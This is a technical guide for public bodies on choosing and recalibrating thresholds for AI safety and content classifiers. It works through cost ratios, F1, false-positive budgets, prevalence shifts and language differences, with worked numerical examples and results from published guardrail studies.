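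With three annotators per text, the share who apply a label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That is too coarse to check a single score, so calibration has to be judged over many texts. The share also depends on whether the annotators are officials or members of the public, and a vote can't settle whether an age limit is lawful discrimination. A predicted share of 0.7 is a good reason for an official to read the message, but the record should state that the score predicts how annotators would vote, so that nobody later quotes it to the claimant as a 70% chance of having broken a rule.

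## Choosing a threshold for each label and each action

If a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, a public body can calculate a threshold from the harm done by wrong flags and by missed ones. The same label needs a different threshold for each action, because the harm of a wrong flag depends on the action it triggers. Wrongly withholding an answer is a nuisance, but wrongly cutting off someone's access may make them lose a benefit.

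### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose a message has probability *p* of carrying the label. Let c_FP be the cost of acting on a harmless message (a false alarm) and c_FN the cost of failing to act on a real violation (a miss). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Acting is the better choice when the second is at least as large as the first, which works out as:

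*p* ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to put a price on a violated right.

The discrimination label can need different thresholds for different actions. If officials judge a miss to be nine times as bad as a wrongly withheld answer, the threshold for withholding an answer is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If they judge a wrongful restriction of a user's access to be fifty times as bad as a miss, the threshold for restricting access is 50/(50 + 1) ≈ 0.98.

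In the example of the assistant with 100,000 messages a day, the 240 flagged messages have a calibrated probability of about 0.33. Withholding the answers to all of them means 160 wrongly withheld answers, but it prevents 80 misses, which together are as bad as 720 wrongly withheld answers. Restricting all 240 senders would also prevent 80 misses, but it would do as much harm as 8,000. UNESCO's conditions forbid its classifier to take either step by itself, but an official making the decision can use the same arithmetic.

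The harm counted for a miss must be only the harm that the action would avert. If withholding the answer already prevents the harm, restricting the user as well averts nothing more, however high the classifier's probability. Only the harm that the user's later messages would do can justify a restriction. Some actions avert only part of the harm. If a warning averts a share *e*, the threshold becomes c_FP / (c_FP + *e* × c_FN). If a miss (c_FN) is nine times as bad as an unnecessary warning (c_FP) and *e* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.18 instead of 0.1.

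A threshold of 0.98 also requires very good calibration. If only 95% of the messages scored 0.98 are real violations, restricting their senders does more than two and a half times as much harm as leaving them alone. To show with 95% confidence that at least 98% of such flags are right, staff would have to check 149 of them and find no mistakes.

Many deployers have neither agreed costs nor calibrated scores, and use one of three other rules.

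| Rule | Where the threshold lies | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) | The costs are agreed and the probabilities calibrated |
| Highest F1 | Half the best F1, if scores are calibrated | Comparing classifiers on one fairly common label |
| False-positive budget | Above nearly all harmless scores | The body wants to promise innocent users a limit |
| Review capacity | At the last case that staff have time to read | A flag only sends the case to a person |

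### Maximising F1

F1 is a convenient target because it doesn't require deciding how serious a missed violation is compared with a false flag. Its formula is 2 × correct flags / (real violations + all flags). In the example, that is 160/340, or 0.47.

Flagging one more text with probability *p* adds 2*p* to the expected numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so flagging more texts helps only until *p* falls to half of F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that with calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. In the example it would be about 0.24.

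Under the cost rule, that threshold implies that a miss is 3.25 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody chose this ratio, and it changes with the quality of the classifier. It would be 1.4 at an F1 of 0.82, and 19 at an F1 of 0.10, the score of opus-research's classifier on "severe toxicity". Maximizing F1 therefore flags people more readily when the classifier is worse. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 0.5. This method can therefore never give a false alarm more weight than a miss, which makes it unsuitable for restricting anybody's access.

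A classifier that can't distinguish violations from harmless texts gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues saw something close to this when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles. For some rare terms, such as "Platypus", the classifier had almost no useful information, and the best F1 was below 0.0005. Maximising the average F1 over all terms set the threshold for "Platypus" at 0.0002, and the software assigned several such terms to more than a third of the articles. The average still looked good because the other terms did well. UNESCO also reports averages over its labels, so a deployer should check how often each label is flagged.

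Another drawback of the F1 rule for a public body is that whether a message gets a flag depends on what other people write. A text with probability 0.1 gets a flag if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other text has probability 0.5, the best threshold is about one third, and the same text does not get a flag. Two citizens who send the same question in different months could get different treatment for no reason that an official could defend.

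Small samples also make the choice of threshold less reliable. Lipton and colleagues analysed an uninformative classifier whose threshold is chosen by trying values on labelled data. A threshold that flags only the top-scoring text can score best by luck if that text happens to be a violation. For a label that applies to one text in a thousand, the chance of this doesn't start to fall until the sample has about a million texts.

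### A budget for false positives

A public body may prefer to promise that the classifier will flag at most 0.1% of harmless messages, and then catch as many violations as it can within that limit. The obvious method is to score a sample of harmless texts and set the threshold so that 0.1% of them score above it.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) set a threshold on each of 1,000 simulated datasets so that the false-positive rate in the sample was at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true false-positive rate within that limit, and cross-validation did no better. A cut-off estimated from a sample is about as likely to be too low as too high.

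Their remedy is to choose a stricter cut-off, by an amount that depends on the size of the sample. The deployer scores *n* harmless texts that played no part in training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and flags only new texts that score above the *k*-th. This cut-off is too low only if at least *k* of the *n* texts fell below the ideal one, which exactly a share α of harmless texts exceed. Each text does so with probability 1 − α, so:

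chance of exceeding the budget ≤ sum from *j* = *k* to *n* of C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − α)^*j* × α^(*n* − *j*)

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* texts from *n*. The deployer chooses the smallest *k* for which this sum is at most 5%, or whatever level of risk it accepts. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any distribution of scores.

The table shows the results for a budget of 0.1% and a 5% risk of exceeding it.

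| Harmless texts in the sample | Sample texts that a plain 0.1% cut-off would flag | Sample texts that the guaranteed threshold may flag | False-positive rate to expect on average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,995 | 2 | 0 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.05% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.07% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 83 | 0.08% |

With a small sample, the deployer must set a higher threshold to meet the guarantee, which leaves part of the budget unused and misses more violations. The deployer can lower the threshold as more data comes in and catch some of the violations it would have missed.

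No threshold chosen this way can give the guarantee with fewer than 2,995 harmless texts. The same minimum applies to testing an existing threshold. If the true false-positive rate were 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms in *n* harmless texts would be 0.999^*n*, which drops below 5% at *n* = 2,995. So a claim that the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms, or roughly 4,750 with one. UNESCO's test had about six false alarms among 3,748 texts, so it can't support such a claim.

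Some guarantees need many more texts. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula under which the false-positive rate exceeds the budget by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of texts and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For 3,000 texts and a δ of 5%, that margin is 2.5 percentage points, or 25 times the budget. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take 1.8 million texts. The margin is so large because the formula covers all possible thresholds at once, whereas Tong and colleagues calculate the risk for the one in use.

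The quality of the sample matters as well as its size. Three thousand messages from the example assistant would contain about three real violations, which somebody has to find and remove. An overlooked violation probably has a high score, so even one can raise a threshold set at the top of the "harmless" scores. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that such labelling errors make the method too cautious, and corrects for them by using a lower-ranked score as the threshold. The guarantee also assumes that future harmless messages resemble the sample, which can easily be untrue in a new deployment.

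A threshold set by a false-positive budget has the advantage of not moving when prevalence changes. As violations become more common, the same text becomes more likely to be one, so a threshold that minimises total errors moves down and flags more innocent people. In a calculation in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), such a threshold reached a false-positive rate of 25.7% when one class was twice as common as the other, while a threshold with a 5% budget did not move. However, the budget doesn't limit misses, so a poor classifier can keep within a budget of 0.1% and find hardly any violations.

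For some labels, such as harm to children, officials may want to limit misses instead. The mathematics is the same with the two groups swapped. To guarantee at 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most 5% of violations, a deployer needs at least 59 labelled violations, and they must include the kinds that the classifier tends to overlook. The software package *HNPclassifier* (2026) extends the method to ordered classes, such as levels of severity. It sets the thresholds one after another to limit the risk of placing a case in too low a class.

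### A limit set by review capacity

If a flag only sends a case to an official, the number of officials can determine the threshold. An official who needs five minutes per case can review about 80 in a working day, so the example's 240 flags would take three officials. With two, the service would have to raise the threshold until it flagged only about 160 cases a day.

A threshold that produces an average of 240 flags a day will produce more than 240 on almost half of days. The service needs either spare capacity or a rule for the overflow, such as reading the cases with the highest probability first.

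Estimates of the review workload depend on the traffic used to make them. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of Alibaba's safety filter on two datasets that the paper treats as harmless. The filters flagged 0.14% to 0.24% of the answers in Alpaca, a set of routine instructions, but 4.4% to 5.4% of those in WildChat, which consists of real conversations with ChatGPT. At 100,000 answers a day, the Alpaca rates suggest 140 to 240 cases and the WildChat rates 4,400 to 5,400. Some of the WildChat flags are probably correct, but reviewers would still have to read them all.

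A second check by a larger model can reduce the load. When Lin and colleagues added one, the share of Alpaca answers blocked fell from 0.215% to 0.056%. The larger model checks only what the first one flags, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch what the first one missed.

Staff capacity doesn't indicate how harmful the unread cases are. If staff only have time to read cases with a probability above 0.33, the service is in effect treating a miss as only twice as bad as an unnecessary review. Officials who believe a miss is nine times as bad would want to read everything above 0.1. They can use the number of cases between 0.1 and 0.33 to measure the harm caused by the staff shortage, which is a better argument for hiring than the length of the queue. Lowering the threshold because reviewers have time to spare is also a mistake, since it exposes more harmless conversations to officials.

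### How false alarms add up

A false-positive rate of 0.5% sounds low for a single label. With twelve labels at this rate, and false alarms that occur independently, the share of harmless texts with at least one flag is:

1 − 0.995^12 = 5.8%

In the example, that would be about 5,800 harmless messages a day instead of 160, and precision would fall from one third to about 1.4%.

Real labels aren't independent. A message about a face-recognition camera in a school might trigger the labels for surveillance, privacy and harm to children together. If all twelve labels raised false alarms on the same texts, the share of harmless texts flagged would stay at 0.5%. If no two labels ever raised a false alarm on the same text, it would be 6%. The simplest way to measure the actual share is to count the harmless texts that get any flag.

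To keep the total at the example's 0.16%, each of twelve independent labels could flag only 0.013% of harmless texts, or one in 7,500. Supporting that figure for a single label takes about 22,500 harmless texts without a false alarm. One sample can serve all twelve labels, but it must be larger because testing more labels raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. Showing with 95% confidence that one label flags at most 0.1% of harmless texts takes at least 2,995 texts without a false alarm, and showing it for all twelve together takes about 5,500.

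False alarms also accumulate for each person. At 0.16% per message, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a year has a 15% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because people return to the same subjects. A claimant in a long dispute about an automated decision may be flagged repeatedly, while most other users never are. A service that restricts users after a certain number of flags could restrict that claimant for repeating one harmless complaint.

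### How current systems set their thresholds

PGuard comes closest to one threshold per label. It uses the internal activity of the language model it protects to score text for 29 categories of risk, from drug crimes to personal privacy. Lin and colleagues used validation data to tune a separate threshold for each category, with one set for users' messages, another for answers, and further sets for inputs that contain images. The thresholds range from 10% to 99%.

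These numbers are settings for a particular model, not judgements about harm. In one version of PGuard, the threshold for personal privacy is 75% for messages and 45% for answers. In another version, built on the same language model, it is 46% for messages and 91% for answers. How much privacy matters in messages and answers doesn't depend on the version, so the difference must come from how each version scores texts. A public body would therefore have no reason to use either set of thresholds with another classifier.

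PGuard also checks an answer while the model is still writing it. If it scores an answer of 500 word pieces at every tenth piece, it makes 1,450 comparisons (50 positions times 29 categories), and any one of them can raise a flag. Neighbouring scores are closely related, so false alarms increase less than they would with independent labels, but a threshold tested on single texts would still be too low. The deployer decides whether a flag leads to a report, an interruption or a change in the answer. PGuard supplies the same thresholds for all three actions, so a deployer who wants different thresholds for each action has to derive them.

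*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) lets the deployer choose which categories count and set the threshold in each request, so a school service and a tax service could share one filter. The filter is a language model that outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" is the score. All the selected categories share one score, so a deployer who wants a stricter threshold for privacy than for violence has to send the text twice.

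The filter has three named settings, at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the names are easy to misread. Wang and Li explain that high sensitivity means acting on weaker signals, which requires a low threshold, but their formula assigns "low" to 0.3 and "high" to 0.7. An administrator who chose "high" to catch more violations might get the setting that catches the fewest. A deployer should therefore record the number, not just the name. The range is also too narrow to include the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.98 in the discrimination example. If the scores were calibrated, 0.3 would suit a miss that is 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.7 would suit a false alarm that is 2.3 times as bad as a miss.

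Platforms differ in what they forbid, so the filter in *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, divided into five levels of severity. A strict service flags texts that score 20 or more, a moderate one 40 or more, and a loose one 60 or more. The deployer can instead choose the threshold with the highest F1 on a small labelled set.

The test used 2,000 user messages and 2,000 answers in English, half of them benign. The correct verdicts differed by level of strictness, and the other systems also got thresholds or instructions adapted to each level. The table gives each system's average F1 over the three levels and its F1 at its worst level.

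| | Messages, average | Messages, worst level | Answers, average | Answers, worst level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.803 | 0.758 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 0.803 | 0.766 | 0.787 | 0.758 |
| Best other system in each column | 0.773 | 0.738 | 0.774 | 0.748 |

The gain in average F1 is 5.9% for messages and 3.7% for answers. (Ding and colleagues give 9.64% for answers in their text, which doesn't match their own results.) Most of the gain comes from the score, since it already beats the other systems on average with fixed thresholds. Qwen3Guard, an ordinary safety filter, had an F1 on messages of 0.830 under the strict rules but only 0.671 under the loose ones, even with a threshold tuned for each level. Its score reflects its confidence that a text is unsafe, which is a poor guide to how bad the text is.

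For the same reason, the cost rule doesn't work on FlexGuard's score. A score of 60 means "serious", not a 60% chance of a violation. Ding and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that they rescaled the training scores so that texts labelled safe fell between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 40 and 100. In the cost rule, severity belongs in the cost of a miss, so a deployer with both a probability and a severity score could act on more severe violations at a lower probability. The gain in F1 may also not carry over to a public service, because half the test texts were benign, against 99.9% in the example.

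### Who sets the costs

OpenGuardrails leaves the threshold to "administrators", and PGuard's developers tuned theirs before release. In a public body, neither a system administrator nor a supplier should decide how many innocent claimants may go without an answer for each violation the service stops. Ding and colleagues concede that definitions of harm and strictness are "inherently normative" and differ between cultures and jurisdictions, and they advise deployers to set thresholds for their own policies.

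The official who answers for the service, and who would have to defend a wrongful refusal before a court or a parliament, is best placed to choose the thresholds. Data scientists can tell that official what each threshold would do, and lawyers can say which actions are unlawful at any probability and so need no threshold. People who use the service should also have a say, because a false alarm hurts the claimant, while a miss may hurt a third party or only embarrass the office. An office that weighs these harms alone may give too much weight to its own embarrassment.

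It is easier to choose a threshold by asking how many wrong decisions are acceptable, because few people can say offhand whether a miss is nine times as bad as a withheld answer. A threshold of 0.1 means accepting up to nine wrongly withheld answers to stop one violation, and a threshold of 0.98 means accepting up to one wrongful restriction for every 49 justified ones. The acceptable ratio may differ between services, since a withheld reply about an eviction deadline does more damage than one about museum opening hours. The body should record the ratio, the reasons for it and who approved it, so that people can see that a later change of threshold is a change of policy.

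When people disagree about how much worse a miss is than a withheld answer, the first step is to check whether the disagreement affects any cases. Suppose one department thinks a miss is four times as bad, which gives a threshold of 0.2, and another thinks it is nineteen times as bad, which gives 0.05. In the example, every message has a probability of either 0.33 or 0.0002, so both departments would withhold the same 240 answers. In a real service, some messages would fall between 0.05 and 0.2, and the departments would disagree only about those. Officials can read a sample of them together, which may settle the matter faster than debating ratios.

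If the parties can't agree on a threshold, the disputed cases can go to a person or get a milder response that all of them accept. For a severe action such as cutting off access, the public body should use the highest threshold any party proposes, or leave the action switched off until they agree. A false-positive budget can serve as a further limit, because people who disagree about how serious a miss is may still agree on how many innocent users the service may flag.

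## Why a threshold must be set again for each deployment

A public body that downloads a classifier often gets a file of thresholds with it, as UNESCO's users do. The developers tuned those thresholds on their own texts. The service that uses the classifier can differ from the developers' setting in five ways, and each needs a different fix.

| What differs | Effect at the old threshold | What a reset requires |
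|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Precision changes, while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same | An estimate of the local prevalence |
| Harmless traffic | The false-positive rate changes | Local harmless texts |
| Language or dialect | Recall and the false-positive rate can both change | Local labelled texts, and sometimes retraining |
| Policy or costs | Flags follow an outdated rule or weigh the harms wrongly | New labels for a new rule, arithmetic for new costs |
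| Model version | Any score may move | Stored harmless texts, scored again |

### Different prevalence

Suppose four services differ only in prevalence. Each receives 100,000 texts a day and uses the same classifier, with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.16%.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50%, as in many test sets | 40,000 | 80 | 99.8% |
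| 1% | 800 | 158 | 83% |
| 0.1%, as in the running example | 80 | 160 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 160 | 5% |

A threshold based on a false-positive budget can stay the same across deployments, but one based on costs has to change with prevalence. In the running example, a flag has a 0.33 probability of being correct, well above the threshold of 0.1 for withholding an answer. In a service with a prevalence of 0.01%, the same flag has a probability of 0.05, which is below the threshold.

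The correction for prevalence follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a text carries the label are the product of two factors. One is the odds for any text in the service, π/(1 − π), where π is the prevalence. The other is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the text's score is among violations than among harmless texts. The likelihood ratio stays the same in a new service as long as violations and harmless texts each look the way they did before. So the deployer only has to divide by the old prevalence odds and multiply by the new ones:

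new odds = old odds × [π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)]

A score of 0.9 calibrated on a balanced test set has odds of 9 to 1, and the test set's prevalence odds are 1 to 1. In a service where one text in a thousand is a violation, the prevalence odds are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are 9/999, or about 0.009, so the probability that a text with this score is a violation falls from 90% to about 0.9%.

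The same thing happens to the Platt-scaled scores in the earlier example, where 85 of the 900 labelled texts were violations. The highest score, 0.51, falls to about 0.01 when only 0.1% of texts are violations.

On the logit scale, the correction adds the same constant to every score, −6.9 when moving from a balanced set to a rate of one in a thousand. It therefore changes only the intercept and keeps the texts in the same order. A deployer can correct the probabilities and leave the threshold at 0.1, or leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to 0.991. Both options flag the same texts, but correcting the probabilities is safer because some services don't supply scores precise enough for the higher thresholds. On the uncorrected scale, the threshold of 0.98 for restricting a user's access would become 0.99998, but the commercial model Jev, for example, returns probabilities rounded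 to two decimals.

Prevalence can also change within a service. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after an outage. The formula multiplies the odds by six, so a message that had a 50% chance of being a complaint before the outage has an 86% chance after it. A benefits office that sends out a batch of faulty letters could see a similar jump in complaints.

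Each label needs its own correction, because some labels are far rarer than others. For *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) collected 138,000 comments from Singaporean forums, choosing half of them from threads likely to contain abuse. Even so, language models labelled only 0.06% of the comments as encouraging self-harm, compared with 7.3% as toxic.

### Estimating prevalence without labels

The correction needs the new prevalence, which a new service usually doesn't know. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a way to estimate it from unlabelled texts in 2002. Their method is an instance of expectation–maximisation (EM), which repeats two steps:

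1. Correct the probability of every new text with the formula, using the current estimate of prevalence.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate.

The procedure starts with the prevalence in the calibration data and stops when its estimate no longer changes. Suppose a classifier calibrated on a balanced set gives every text either 0.9 or 0.1. In a new service, 180 of 1,000 texts score 0.9. The average score is 0.244, so the estimate falls from 50% to 24.4%. Correcting the scores for this prevalence lowers the average to 16.2%, and the next three rounds give 13.2%, 11.7% and 11.0%, approaching the true value of 10%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* points out that the procedure is practical for complex data because it doesn't have to model the texts themselves. The work per round grows in proportion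 to the number of texts.

Saerens and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with a small neural network trained on 500 cases of each class. When the true prevalence was 20%, the average estimate was 21.4%. When it was 10%, the estimate was 14.7%, still closer than the 18.1% from an older method. The imperfect correction raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true prevalence. They also described a statistical test for whether the prevalence has changed, which detected every change in all ten runs and gave no false alarms.

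However, 10% was the lowest prevalence they tried, a hundred times that of the running example. An error of five percentage points is tolerable at 10% and useless at 0.1%. The older method shows why rare labels are so difficult. It works backwards from the share of texts flagged, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*:

prevalence = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With 240 flags among 100,000 messages, a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.16%, the formula correctly gives a prevalence of 0.1%. But UNESCO's test only narrows the false-positive rate to between about 0.06% and 0.35%. For the same 240 flags, the formula gives 225 violations a day at a rate of 0.06%, none at 0.24%, and a negative number at 0.35%. EM can't return a negative prevalence, but it also depends on knowing how often harmless texts get high scores.

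According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), EM finds the true prevalence only if the classifier is fully calibrated and reasonably accurate, and later work rarely mentions the accuracy requirement. The calibration of UNESCO's classifier is unknown, so a deployer still needs the labelled texts before using EM.

### Good ranking with poor thresholds

A classifier can rank texts almost perfectly and still have no single threshold that works in every deployment. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random harmless text. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

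TypeSafe's Jev answers questions about a text with probabilities that the company describes as calibrated. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested it without training examples on 7,193 items from 44 benchmarks of bad behaviour by AI systems, including privacy violations, social bias and deception. On the 31 benchmarks that suited a general yes-or-no question, its median AUROC was 0.886.

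Jev's probabilities were much less reliable. With all the benchmarks pooled, the expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.047, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168. Perfectly calibrated scores would have shown about 0.074 by chance in samples of this size. Jev scored too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and the errors cancelled out in the pool. On a typical benchmark, its average probability was 12.5 percentage points away from the actual share of failures. A public body that buys a classifier based on a pooled calibration figure could therefore get badly wrong probabilities in its own service.

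Fitting the threshold on ten labelled items raised the median F1 from 0.706, at a threshold of 0.5, to 0.793. This was three quarters of the gain from fitting it on about half the items, which raised the median to 0.822. But the ten-item gain came from benchmarks whose labels nobody had checked against people or known answers, and mostly from four where Jev ranked items well but gave them low scores. On benchmarks with validated labels, fitting the threshold on ten items lowered F1 by 0.025.

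Ten items would also be of little use in the running example. The benchmarks contain many failures, but ten random messages to the assistant have only a 1% chance of including a violation.

Results from Iqbal and colleagues suggest that changes in prevalence don't explain all calibration error. They compared Jev with other models on five public datasets, including one on hate speech, and resampled the test texts to change only the class frequencies. Under moderate changes, the calibration error of most systems rose by less than 1.5 percentage points. Jev's error on hate speech was already 27.9 points before any change.

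They also set a threshold for each model so that it would accept the 80% of cases it was most confident about. On financial news, Jev was wrong in 20.5% of the cases it accepted before the shift and 20.9% after it. DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on that task, was wrong in 7.9% of the cases it accepted before the shift, so the choice of model affected the error rate far more than the change in prevalence did.

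The two studies agree more than they first appear to. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Jev's base rates were also wrong from the start, rather than because of a shift. Iqbal and colleagues' moderate shifts are small compared with the move from a test set to live traffic. The bank's outage multiplies the odds of a complaint by six, while going from a balanced test set to one violation in a thousand divides the odds of a violation by 999. Under Iqbal and colleagues' stronger shifts, Jev's calibration error on hate speech grew by 2.5 points, compared with 0.7 for DeBERTa.

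Both studies also found that EM is a poor substitute for labels. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it lowered Jev's median F1 from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690. In Iqbal and colleagues' tests, EM helped slightly. On hate speech, it reduced Jev's ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254. Calibrating on labelled texts before applying EM reduced it to 0.071.

EM also needs a starting prevalence, which a model without training data for the task doesn't have. Iqbal and colleagues used the model's average prediction. When they used the true class frequencies instead, EM increased the calibration error for every such model on hate speech and financial news. The formula divides by the starting prevalence, so that number has to match the bias already in the scores.

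### Different harmless traffic

Harmless texts differ from one deployment to another, and the prevalence correction doesn't account for this. These differences can do more damage than a change in prevalence, because nearly all the traffic is harmless.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured the effect on detectors for jailbreaks, messages written to get around a language model's safety training. They set each threshold so that 5% of 200 instructions from Dolly, a curated dataset, would raise a false alarm. On other Dolly instructions, the false-alarm rate of one detector, MTK, stayed near 5%. They then applied the thresholds to the harmless messages in ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real chatbot users.

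| Language model that MTK protected | Target | False-positive rate on real messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3 | 5% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2 | 5% | 23.6% |
| Vicuna | 5% | 25.2% |
| Mistral | 5% | 27.2% |

Other detectors had the same problem. On the real conversations in WildChat, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

A sample of 200 is small, so some of the excess could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone should rarely push the rate above 9%, and most results were higher. Equally small samples of real messages also gave lower false-positive rates than the Dolly sample. Removing messages with obvious signs of a jailbreak from WildChat changed little. The most likely explanation is that real users' messages are written differently from curated instructions, and that the detectors give this unfamiliar writing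 higher scores.

Setting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat brought the rate on other ToxicChat messages down to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds also carried over better, though still imperfectly, between the two collections of real messages than from Dolly to either. So another public body's traffic is probably a better starting point than a curated test set, but the deployer still has to check the result.

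Calibrating a classifier's scores doesn't remove the need to set its threshold again for each deployment, because the calibration curve is also fitted to particular traffic. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested seven models that judge images and text. They set thresholds for 5% false positives on one benchmark and applied them to another, where the average false-positive rate was 16% to 17%. When they calibrated the scores on the first benchmark before setting the thresholds, the average rate on the second was 17% to 19.5%.

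UNESCO's false-positive rate of 0.16% comes from an existing safety dataset, not from messages people send to a public office. If the rate in the running example rose to 5%, the classifier would flag 4,995 harmless messages a day instead of 160. Including the 80 correct flags, the total would rise from 240 to 5,075, and precision would fall from 33% to 1.6%. If each official reviewed 80 cases a day, reading them all would take 64 officials instead of three.

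Such a jump is larger than the two- to fivefold increases for MTK, but the share of answers that Alibaba's filter flagged in the PGuard tests rose by a similar factor between routine instructions and WildChat.

A change in harmless traffic can also make prevalence estimates wrong. If the service still assumed a false-positive rate of 0.16%, the extra flags would raise the estimate from the formula above to about 6,200 violations a day, when there are only 100. The prevalence correction would then multiply every message's odds by about 65, and harmless people would look far more suspicious because the classifier was making more mistakes. A sudden rise in flags is therefore a reason for staff to read a sample before anyone updates the prevalence.

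Resetting the threshold is simple if the public body has harmless messages from its own deployment. It scores them and picks a cut-off from the ranked scores, with the safety margin for small samples described earlier. It can collect the messages in a trial on live traffic.

### Different language or dialect

A new threshold helps only if the classifier still tends to score violations higher than harmless texts. When the language or style is unfamiliar, the two may get similar scores, and then no threshold can separate them.

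UNESCO's classifier may have this problem. Its average F1 fell from 0.817 to 0.447 on the second test, which used 1,901 freshly generated texts. The language model Qwen3-32B wrote those texts as well as the synthetic training texts, so a letter from an actual claimant would probably differ even more from the training texts. We can't tell from F1 alone how many violations the classifier missed. If recall in the running example halved to 0.4 and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the classifier would catch 40 violations a day instead of 80, and precision would fall from a third to a fifth.

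The second test was balanced across groups of people and showed a weakness on gender. The average F1 was 0.380 on texts about gender, compared with 0.479 for race and 0.458 for disability. UNESCO has marked gender for investigation. Performance on gender had seemed fine in the first test, at 0.795, but that test had too few texts on race and disability to judge performance on either.

| Language | Average F1 |
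|---|---:|
| French | 0.840 |
| Spanish | 0.822 |
| English | 0.804 |
| Russian | 0.779 |
| Arabic (experimental version) | 0.366 |

The classifier does about equally well in the four supported languages on familiar texts, but these figures come from the first, easier test and don't show how the languages compare on new texts. It failed on Arabic because the underlying network learned from English and splits Arabic writing into unsuitable pieces. UNESCO found that its small add-on couldn't fix this, and a different threshold wouldn't either.

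Even a local variety of English can cause problems for general filters. Singlish, widely spoken in Singapore, mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and has its own insults. For example, some people use CECA, the abbreviation of a trade agreement with India, as a slur for Indian nationals. Foo and Khoo, who work for Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, trained the first version of the LionGuard filter on Singaporean comments and compared it with general tools. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. LionGuard scored 0.819, OpenAI's moderation tool 0.675, Google's Perspective 0.588 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.459. The comparison favours LionGuard somewhat, since the same language models labelled both its training data and the test data.

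The same threshold also had different effects on different classifiers. At 0.5, LionGuard had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.81, while OpenAI's tool had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.56. An agency that switched from OpenAI's tool to LionGuard and kept the threshold would catch more unsafe comments, but a larger share of its flags would be false. Both tools would have lower precision in the running example, because unsafe content is rarer there. About 6% of the comments in the dataset were unsafe, and at the running example's prevalence of 0.1%, LionGuard's precision would be roughly 2%.

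For the second version, Tan and colleagues compared sources of training data. The classifier's average F1 was 80.3% when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3% when trained only on public English data, and 81.5% when trained on both, so adding the public data to the local comments raised it by only 1.2 percentage points. A public body with little money would probably gain more from collecting a modest set of local texts than from paying for a larger model.

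On a benchmark that covers several of Singapore's languages, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1% in Singlish and 66.6% in Tamil, both at a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's tool had 64.0% in Singlish and 7.4% in Tamil, which suggests that it flagged almost none of the harmful Tamil texts. An average across languages would hide these gaps, so a service should check the error rates for each language it accepts. If a classifier ranks messages in a language well but scores them too high or too low, the service should set a separate threshold for that language. If the ranking is poor, messages in that language have to go to a person or a different classifier.

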